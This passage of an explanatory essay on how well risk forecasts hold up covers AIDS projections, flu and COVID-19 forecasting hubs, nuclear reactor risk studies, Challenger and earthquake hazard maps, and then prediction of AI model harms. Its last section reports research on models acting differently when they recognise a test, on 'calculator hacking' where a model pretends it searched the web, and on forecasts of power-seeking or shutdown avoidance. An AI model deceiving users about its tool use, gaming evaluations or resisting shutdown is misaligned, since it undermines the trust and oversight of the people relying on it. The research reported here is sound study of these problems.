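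Other evidence available in 1990 contradicted the projection. According to CDC's *Epidemiology of HIV/AIDS*, people have HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, for an average of 8 to 11 years before they develop symptoms. AIDS case counts therefore mostly reflect infections from years earlier. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, reports that critics immediately pointed to blood surveys from the late 1980s. These suggested that the number of Americans who already had HIV was about five times the number Bregman and Langmuir expected ever to get AIDS. Most of those people were going to fall ill unless treatment became much better.

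The *Journal of the American Medical Association* had printed the paper with two critical editorials by researchers from the CDC and the National Cancer Institute. Its editor said that three "world-class" reviewers had urged publication and that only time would tell. The decision to publish seems defensible, since the journal printed a clear prediction alongside the objections to it. But Bregman was already telling reporters that the findings suggested a need to re-evaluate AIDS strategy.

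### From infections to cases

Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail, who wrote one of the editorials, had published a better method in 1986. "Back-calculation" treats the cases in year t as the result of earlier infections:

A(t) = ∫ I(x) H(t − x) dx

To calculate A(t), the number of new AIDS cases in year t, multiply H(t − x), the number of people infected x years earlier, by I(x), the chance that an infected person falls ill after x years, and add up the results for every x. Suppose 1,000 people catch a virus in year 1, 2,000 catch it in year 2, and nobody catches it after that. If a tenth of each group falls ill in each of the ten years after infection, there are 100 cases in year 2, 300 a year from year 3 to year 11, and 200 in year 12. Cases stay at their peak for nine years after infections stop. Epidemiologists work backwards from the observed cases to the infections that would have produced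 them, and then forwards to predict new cases.

CDC's *HIV and AIDS* estimates that new infections in the United States peaked at about 150,000 a year in the mid-1980s and then fell to about 40,000. Bregman and Langmuir were therefore right that the epidemic had turned, in that fewer people were catching the virus, but they had applied their forecasting method to AIDS cases instead of new infections.

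Back-calculation was not very accurate at first either. Among the early forecasts of total AIDS cases through 1991 that Rothenberg compares, two back-calculations ranged from 84,000 to 295,000, and five extrapolations from 185,000 to 324,000. The CDC's count was 230,941, or about 272,500 with an adjustment for missing cases. Bloom and Glied's *Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S.* (1992) found that both methods had tended to predict too many cases, mainly because infections among gay men had fallen sharply from 1983 to 1985. Back-calculation is weakest on recent infections, since few of those people have fallen ill yet. But its users knew which quantities they were missing, whereas someone who has only a bell curve has little idea what to correct when it turns out to be wrong. Rothenberg reports that the CDC's projections came closer to the actual numbers as estimates of infections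 and of the delay before illness improved.

Back-calculation also depends on complete records. GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, estimated in 1989 that the data behind national forecasts might have captured only about two thirds of cases of AIDS and other fatal HIV-related illnesses. Doctors in Japan used to have to report when a patient they knew to have HIV developed AIDS. In 1999, officials made these reports optional because they found them confusing. Nishiura points out that nobody then had a total count of AIDS cases, which back-calculation needs.

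Researchers used bell curves again during the COVID-19 pandemic. *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* applied Farr's rule to outbreaks in many countries. In April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, whose forecasts the White House used, fitted a similar symmetrical curve to deaths and projected about 60,000 in the United States by early August. The actual number by then was more than 150,000, and the institute had already switched to a model that included transmission.

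### Forecasting hubs

Epidemiologists had a better way to find out which forecasts to trust. Since 2013 the CDC has run a yearly influenza forecasting challenge called FluSight, and in April 2020 researchers at the University of Massachusetts set up a similar COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, teams submitted predictions in a common format before the outcomes were known. They gave ranges as well as single numbers, so the organisers could check whether, for example, about 95 percent of outcomes fell within the 95 percent ranges. The organisers also scored a baseline forecast, which mostly assumed that next week would be like this week.

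Many models failed to beat the baseline. When the COVID-19 organisers evaluated 27 models' forecasts of deaths, about two thirds beat it. In FluSight's forecasts of hospital admissions, 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the 2021–22 season and 12 of 18 did in the next. A team that published only its successes could easily have hidden a failure to beat the baseline.

Errors in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead. Deaths were easier to predict than cases, at least for a few weeks, because most of the people who will die in the next fortnight are already ill. There is much less warning of a rise in cases. Most teams' forecasts of cases beat the baseline on average, but they were least reliable when cases were changing fast, which was when hospitals most needed them. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, fewer than half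 of the outcomes fell within the forecasts' 95 percent ranges.

Combining models helped more consistently than trying to pick the best one. If one team predicts 80 deaths and another 130, and 100 people die, their average of 105 is closer than either. For COVID-19 deaths in the United States, the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. In a European hub covering 32 countries, the combined forecast beat 91 percent of individual models' forecasts of deaths and 83 percent of their forecasts of cases. In FluSight, however, it came second in one season and fifth in the next. Averaging also doesn't help if every team makes the same mistake, such as underestimating how fast a wave will grow.

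### Why some predictions improved

Prediction in these fields became good where events were frequent, feedback came quickly and conditions were stable. The COVID-19 hub had data on thousands of deaths and a new test of its forecasts every week, but the forecasts still failed when the epidemic changed direction. Frequent events and fast feedback help forecasters detect a change, but usually only after it has happened.

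Slow feedback is less of a problem when causes keep having the same effects. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, but what Doll and Hill learned from men who had started smoking before the First World War still applied to their grandsons, because lungs react to smoke in much the same way across generations. Heart-risk scores carried over only partly from one population to another. The effect of high blood pressure was similar, but the average risk differed, so researchers had to keep measuring it.

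Feedback also has to reach people willing to change the method. Users of the US military's electronics handbook had frequent failures to learn from, but its errors went uncorrected for decades because contracts kept requiring its predictions. The CDC, by contrast, revised its AIDS projections every couple of years and published each new set, so anyone could see how far off the previous set had been.

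## Predicting rare catastrophes

The CDC could check its AIDS projections against tens of thousands of new cases a year, but nuclear engineers may wait decades for a serious accident to check their risk estimates against. By then, many of the reactors they assessed will have closed. In the meantime, they have only a record of years without an accident, which is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

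### No failures so far

Suppose a surgeon has performed 100 operations of a new kind and no patient has died. If the true risk of death is p, the chance of 100 survivals is (1 − p)^100. This is about 37 percent if the risk is 1 percent, and about 5 percent if the risk is 3 percent. The surgeon can be fairly confident that the risk is below 3 percent, but a risk of 1 percent would fit the record quite well.

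If nothing has gone wrong in n trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk per trial is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". It comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n trials without a failure when each has risk p, equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule because some were claiming a death rate of zero for keyhole operations, which were then spreading fast.

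The rule also gives the length of test needed to support a claimed failure rate. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* starts from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them about 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to 64 million, but then a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass half the time. Waymo built its long record only by first putting its cars on public roads.

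Software that must almost never fail is even harder to test. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, for it to fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

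Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined the shortcut of extrapolating a program's reliability from the bugs that programmers have already fixed, since each bug found tends to cause failures less often than the one before. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent for the first bug to 0.08 percent for the sixth. If this trend continued, the programmers would reach the one-in-a-billion target after fixing 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

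The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. If each version is wrong once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together in only about three runs in a trillion. But different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding errors than they would expect if the errors were independent. Engineers also cannot establish independence by testing. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing has only about an 8 percent chance of revealing it.

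Engineers use such software anyway. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard accepts that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Multiplying probabilities

Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened if it would require several failures at once, each more common than the accident itself. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which some researchers now want to apply to AI, is based on this idea. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes PRA as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a fire.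 They trace each event through the safety systems that might stop it, and estimate each system's chance of failing from its parts. They multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results for all paths that end in the same kind of damage.

Suppose a reactor core can melt in two ways. In the first, the plant loses power from the grid, which happens once every 20 years, and both backup generators fail to start, each with a chance of 1 in 100. This should happen 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5 × 10^−6 times a year. In the second, a large pipe breaks, which happens once every 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails, with a chance of 1 in 1,000. This adds 1 × 10^−6 a year. The total is 6 × 10^−6 a year, or about one meltdown in 170,000 years. Yet engineers with records from a few hundred reactors could have observed each kind of failure in this calculation separately.

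If one loss of grid power in 200 is due to a flood that also disables both generators, floods add 0.05 × 0.005 = 2.5 × 10^−4 meltdowns a year, and the total rises about 43-fold, to one meltdown in 3,900 years. Moving one generator uphill would greatly reduce this rate, whereas buying better generators would hardly change it.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) makes the same point with the Fukushima plant in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year was about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled 12 of them at once. Raju also describes a 1966 estimate in which General Electric put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at its reactors at one in a million, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would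 fail only once in 100 years (0.01^3). That calculation is valid only if the subsystems fail independently.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. Høyland and Rausand call the study the first serious safety analysis of such a complicated system, despite its weaknesses.

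American reactors of the types in the study had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, this record could rule out only a yearly risk above about 1.5 percent per reactor. The study's estimate was 300 times lower, about 1 in 20,000. Its public summary put the average American's yearly chance of dying in a nuclear accident, with 100 reactors running, at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning. It gave the uncertainty in its accident probabilities as a factor of five either way.

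In 1977 the Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) judged the method sound and recommended using it more. But the group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study had not dealt adequately with failures that share a cause, which would make its estimates too low. It had also used many of the regulators' cautious assumptions and given operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, which would make its estimates too high. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could ever use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the upper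 limit set by operating experience.

The industry's defenders disagreed about the direction of the error more than its size. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, and found its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. Ten weeks later a stuck valve and operators' errors led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed substantially to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's research and rules did not reflect this. The study was therefore more useful for explaining how an accident might happen than for estimating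 how often. Regulators had doubted the estimate with good reason, but they had also neglected the findings about causes.

### Counting meltdowns

The world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. Raju counts eight accidents in which fuel melted at commercial reactors, including three at Fukushima, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. The manufacturers of three newer designs had estimated rates between one per 1.4 million and one per 10 million reactor-years. Even at the highest of these rates, the expected number of accidents over the whole period would be about 0.01. Raju concludes that the industry's estimates are almost certainly wrong, even if Fukushima counts as one accident and reactors have become steadily safer.

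None of the eight accidents happened at a reactor of the new designs, which weakens the comparison. They show that the accident rate for reactors in general is far higher than one in a million. A new design could still be much safer than the old ones, but its builders have far too little operating experience to show this.

Siu and colleagues, writing for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, object to world statistics for a similar reason. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats Chernobyl and a modern American plant as interchangeable, and ignores the changes engineers made after each accident. The estimated rate also depends on which accidents and reactors people count, and published estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year.

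For the United States alone, Siu and colleagues count one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Recent probabilistic risk assessments of American plants give an average rate of about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is 1 − e^(−3,840/20,000), or about 17 percent, so the record is a little worse than the estimates but consistent with them. It is also only weak evidence for them, because Siu and colleagues calculate that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250.

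They also say that PRAs "do not make predictions", any more than someone who knows the odds for two dice is predicting the next throw. But those odds do predict the results of many throws, and anyone can check them in an afternoon. It is hard to see what an estimated accident rate means if it doesn't predict how many accidents to expect. A better defence is that much of a PRA can be checked. The Commission has compared the failure rates PRAs use for pumps, valves and other components with operating experience, and found them generally consistent. For whole safety systems, PRA estimates and estimates from operating experience were reasonably consistent in four of the five types compared. PRAs are also better at comparing two versions of a plant than at estimating the risk of either, because many of the errors are the same in both and partly cancel.

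Siu and colleagues place nuclear PRA at an "intermediate-to-late stage of maturity", based on the number of experienced practitioners, the kind of research they do, and the use of PRA in real decisions. These are reasonable signs of an established profession, but a field could show all of them even if its accident rates were wrong. Since Fukushima, operators in Japan have reported much lower rates than those for comparable plants abroad, which suggests that practitioners do not always reach similar answers.

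### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the investigating commission, found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

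Feynman also reported a much simpler estimate, which required no model of the shuttle. The officer responsible for safety at the launch range had looked up how often earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two such rockets, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per rocket meant about 1 in 50 per flight.

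*Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth. The 24 successful flights before it could rule out only a failure risk above about 12 percent per flight, though they may have reassured people. The joint that failed also shows how a single cause can disable both a part and its backup. It had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if the first leaked, but the cold that morning had stiffened both.

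Around 2010, near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used a modern PRA to recalculate the risk of past flights and got roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68, so these figures are far more believable than 1 in 100,000. However, the analysts knew about both losses when they built the model, so the agreement doesn't test how well it predicts. If the early risk was 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 8 percent (0.9^24). NASA may have been lucky, or the new estimate may be too pessimistic, and we can't tell which from the flights alone.

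### Earthquake hazard maps

Strong earthquakes are also rare in any one town, but an earthquake hazard map covers thousands of towns, so seismic engineers have more places to check its predictions. Most such maps come from probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which the American engineer Allin Cornell introduced in 1968. Analysts list the faults that could affect a site, estimate how often each produces earthquakes of various sizes, and work out how likely each earthquake is to shake the site harder than a chosen level. They multiply each earthquake's frequency by that probability, then add up the results to estimate how often shaking will exceed that level.

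Suppose one fault produces a large earthquake every 200 years, each with a 20 percent chance of shaking a town at more than 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity. A closer fault produces one every 1,000 years, each with an 80 percent chance of shaking the town that hard. The town should experience such shaking an average of 0.2/200 + 0.8/1,000 = 0.0018 times a year, or about once every 560 years. This interval is called the "return period".

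If shaking above the mapped level comes on average once in T years, and at random, the chance that it comes at least once in t years is

1 − e^(−t/T)

Many earthquake-hazard maps use a return period of 475 years, which means that shaking at a given site has a 10 percent chance of exceeding the mapped level in 50 years and a 66 percent chance in 510 years. Shaking should exceed the mapped level at the same percentages of sites over those periods, so a map that was never exceeded at any site would be wrong. Stein, Spencer and Brooks explain in *Metrics for Assessing Earthquake-Hazard Map Performance* that analysts test maps across many sites because waiting at one site would take too long.

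### After Tohoku

The magnitude 9 earthquake that caused the Fukushima accident struck off Japan's Tohoku coast. More than 19,000 people died, most of them in the tsunami. The 2010 edition of Japan's national hazard map had given the area less than a 0.1 percent chance of severe shaking in 30 years, or at most once in 30,000 years, according to Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*. The shaking came within two years of that edition.

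Japan's earthquake hazard mapmakers had expected the trench off Tohoku to break one segment at a time, in earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8. For one stretch they gave a 99 percent chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years. In 2011 five segments broke together in a magnitude 9 earthquake, which released about 150 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.5. Many seismologists had believed that magnitude 9 earthquakes could not happen there. An analysis from 1980 had found them only where young sea floor slides quickly under a continent, and the sea floor off Tohoku is old. But that analysis had few cases to draw on, because fewer than one such earthquake happens per decade worldwide and seismologists have been able to measure them reliably only since about 1950. The pattern disappeared when more cases became available.

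Some of the contrary evidence was available before 2011. The magnitude 9.3 earthquake off Sumatra in 2004 had contradicted the supposed rule. Geologists had found deposits from a huge tsunami that hit the Tohoku coast in 869, and some villages had old stone tablets warning people not to build below a certain height.

Stein, Geller and Liu argue that this was not an isolated failure, since the deadly earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008 and Haiti in 2010 also struck places that maps showed as relatively safe. In Japan, every earthquake that killed ten or more people between 1979 and 2011 hit an area with a relatively low assigned probability. Geller concluded that a map showing the same hazard everywhere would be better than the official one.

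Arthur Frankel of the US Geological Survey replied in *Comment on “Why earthquake hazard maps often fail”* (2013). According to Stein, Spencer and Brooks, he and others argued that these earthquakes were improbable events of the kind a probabilistic map allows for. If a map gives many places a low chance of strong shaking, a few of them can be expected to shake strongly, and critics who look only at disasters are selecting those few places.

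This is a fair objection to judging a map by one earthquake. But governments often redraw their maps after such an event, as Japan did after 2011, and Stein and colleagues think this undermines the objection. Lottery operators don't recalculate the odds after somebody wins unless they think they had them wrong. Japan was surely right to redraw its map after Tohoku, because the mapmakers had left out a magnitude 9 earthquake altogether rather than giving it a low probability.

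### Testing the maps

Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2015), in *Using Historical Intensity Data to Assess Long-Term Performance of Earthquake Hazard Maps*, tested Geller's suggestion on a 510-year record of shaking in Japan. They compared the official maps with randomised maps and with uniform ones, which gave every place the same hazard. The fraction of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level was closer to the expected fraction for both the uniform and the randomised maps than for the official ones. But the official maps did best when the maps were scored by the squared difference between the mapped shaking and the strongest shaking observed at each site.

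The two results are compatible. The first measure resembles calibration, because it depends only on the number of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped value. If a map is meant to be exceeded at one town in ten, it could pass with values far too high for 90 out of 100 towns and far too low for the other ten. The second measure penalises large errors at each place, so it favours maps that distinguish dangerous places from safer ones, which a uniform map cannot do. The official maps apparently contained information about where shaking is strongest, but got its overall level wrong. The test was also easy in one respect, because the mapmakers already knew about many of the earthquakes in the record.

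Chance makes any such test hard to interpret. *How well should probabilistic seismic hazard maps work?* (2016) describes simulations in which researchers invented faults, generated many long earthquake histories from them, and made a map from the same assumptions. On average, the fraction of sites where shaking exceeded the map was close to what the formula predicts, so the arithmetic of PSHA works. But individual histories often gave much higher or lower fractions even though the map was correct. A single earthquake can shake hundreds of sites, so their results are far from independent, and Japan has only one real earthquake history to test maps against.

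A 2024 study by Leah Salditch, Stein and others, reported in Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?*, traced most of the apparent error in the overall level to the way maps are compared with historical records. The study examined maps for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France, all of which seemed to predict stronger shaking than people had historically observed. The maps give shaking in physical units such as acceleration, while the historical records use intensity scales based on what people felt and what damage occurred. The equations that convert one to the other work poorly for very strong shaking, and changing them removed most of the disagreement. Stein said that after ten years on the project he saw no fundamental problem with the maps.

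The faulty conversion may also explain part of the official maps' poor performance in the 2015 test. It does not explain Tohoku, where the map underestimated the hazard because its makers had ruled out an earthquake as large as the one that happened. Even if the method is sound on average, it can misstate the danger to people who live near a fault assigned the wrong maximum magnitude.

### Parkfield

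Seismologists have also tried to forecast individual earthquakes. Their best opportunity seemed to be Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of about 22 years apart. In 1985 the US Geological Survey, drawing on work by William Bakun and Allan Lindh, forecast that the next would probably come around 1988, with a 95 percent chance of it coming before 1993.

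Researchers covered the area with instruments and waited. In October 1992 a smaller earthquake led to a three-day public alert, but the expected one did not follow. It came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the forecast had expired. Its location and size were about as forecast, and the instruments made it one of the best-recorded earthquakes in history, but they recorded no clear warning signs.

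The forecasters had been too confident about the date. The five past gaps ranged from 12 to 32 years, so the record alone hardly justified a margin of about five years. Bakun and Lindh got this margin by treating the 1934 earthquake as early and fitting a regular schedule to the others. A forecaster who assumed only that earthquakes came at random, once in 22 years on average, would have put the chance of a gap of 38 years or more at about one in six.

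### Giving up on dates

Engineers in Italy, Japan and California were designing buildings to resist sideways forces decades before PSHA, without knowing when an earthquake would come. Seismic engineering therefore did not mature simply by replacing the prediction of single earthquakes with design for a range of shaking. Those who tried to predict dates were mainly seismologists, especially after Chinese officials evacuated much of Haicheng before an earthquake in February 1975. Small shocks had served as a warning there, but there was no such warning before the Tangshan earthquake of July 1976, which killed about 240,000 people.

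Even a perfect earthquake forecast would have been of limited use to engineers. A week's notice is enough time to evacuate a weak building but not to rebuild it. A designer needs to know what the building may have to withstand over 50 years or more, so the frequency of strong shaking matters much more than the date of the next earthquake.

Asking about frequency also helped the field mature by making its claims easier to check. A forecast for Parkfield could be tested once in a generation, while a hazard map can be compared with shaking at thousands of sites. Engineers can separately check how shaking weakens with distance or how a steel frame bends. But in some places much of the danger comes from the rarest earthquakes, and for those analysts still depend on judgement about what a fault can do.

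Designing for a range of shaking protects people from some of these misjudgements, depending on how the structure behaves when an earthquake exceeds the design. A ductile building shaken harder than its designers expected will often stay up long enough for people to get out. Most buildings in Tohoku survived the shaking. A sea wall gives much less protection once the water rises above it. Kamaishi's $1.6 billion breakwater collapsed when the tsunami hit it, and 935 people in the city died. According to Stein, Geller and Liu, many of them could have evacuated after the warnings but stayed because they believed they were safe.

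## How well AI risk research predicts

AI developers have to predict some harms that happen every day and others that have never happened. A popular chatbot produces enough small failures to test a forecast within days, but there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate. To predict harms, researchers test a model before release, extend a trend, ask experts, or reason from how training shapes a model. They have checked some tests and expert forecasts against later outcomes, but seldom for the harms people fear most.

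### Benchmarks and real use

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. It has "construct validity" if the score reflects the ability or tendency that its creators meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 53.4 percent gave any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2 percent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The choice of questions can also make a score misleading. For example, a mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will perform with larger numbers.

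Only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A model that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly could plausibly have a true success rate between about 74 and 86 percent, so another model's three-point lead may be due to chance.

A benchmark may predict well even if its creators never checked, and only 8 percent of those in the review concerned alignment, meaning whether models behave as people intend. But some benchmarks predict poorly when checked. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to a note in which METR found that many code changes that pass a well-known programming benchmark would not be accepted into the software they were written for. METR was also considering how to assess whether AI systems would take catastrophic actions, as well as whether they could.

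A safety test can give false reassurance if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite problem at OpenAI, where all six models did worse in tests than when making similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which the agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description of the purpose and a false one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

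A test that makes models look worse than they are can still be risky to rely on. If the result depends on what a model thinks the tester wants, the next model may guess differently, and the test could then make that model look better than it is.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even a realistic test covers far fewer requests than a popular model receives in a day. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a weapon, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent, but a test of 1,000 such requests would almost certainly produce none.

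A model's answers vary, so a request that it usually refuses may succeed once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, got more information from each request by estimating its chance of success. They did this for every request in a small sample, then looked at how the highest chance grew as the sample got larger.

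If the highest chance of success among n requests is 10^(−k), the method assumes that k shrinks by the same proportion whenever n grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds once in 10,000 tries (k = 4) and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 (k = 3), k has fallen by a quarter. It should then be 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.69 for 100,000, which means the riskiest of 100,000 requests should succeed about once in 49 tries.

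Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes tested, the method underestimated the riskiest request 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to the whole sample, underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

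A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough for a developer to judge whether a problem will appear in the first week or almost never. The larger doubt is whether the forecasts would hold for real users, because another language model wrote the requests and the small sample came from the same pool as the large one. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a better model. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes, which made the Framingham heart score inaccurate outside Framingham. They also forecast whether models would choose to gain power or avoid being switched off, but only in multiple-choice questions.

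A developer may want examples of a rare behaviour as well as its frequency, to see what it looks like and what triggers it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of generating examples that resemble what the model would produce itself. No training method from earlier research beat a simple baseline, which samples the model repeatedly to collect examples of the behaviour and then trains a copy of the model on them.

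### Predictions made before a release

OpenAI has run the closest AI equivalent of a forecasting hub's test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new, unreleased model write the next reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the rates it found as their forecast for the new model. After the release, they ran the same grader on the model's real conversations.

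For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the forecasting software after the release. They also examined three earlier releases. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before.

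A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, was harder to beat. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was about the same. Many influenza models similarly failed to beat the assumption that next week would be like this week. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A forecast is most useful when the change is large, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much.

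The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so using last month's rates as the forecast would probably give a high correlation too. Another weakness is that the same grader scored both the forecast and the outcome. If the grader can't detect some kind of deception, it will miss it in both sets of conversations, and the forecast will look accurate.

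The simulation is clearly more realistic than traditional evaluations. When OpenAI asked a model to pick out tests, it labeled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the items in every traditional evaluation, compared with 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of the real ones. Outsiders can also use the method. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. Outsiders would still need the company to publish the outcomes to check their forecasts.

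OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's methods. Deployment simulation is much less useful for predicting catastrophes. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that old conversations may never trigger a danger that comes from a model's new abilities.

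### Trends that changed speed

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed loss as a shared measure that companies could use to set safety limits.

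Loss has seemed like a good candidate for forecasting because it follows "scaling laws", which relate it to the computation used in training:

L = E + A/C^α

C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Suppose the removable part of the loss is 0.50 and each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of what remains. The first three increases then lower the loss by 0.10, 0.08 and 0.064. If computation grows by the same percentage every year, the loss should therefore fall by less each year.

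Pretraining loss began to fall faster instead. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, a related measure, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. If the figures use natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent.

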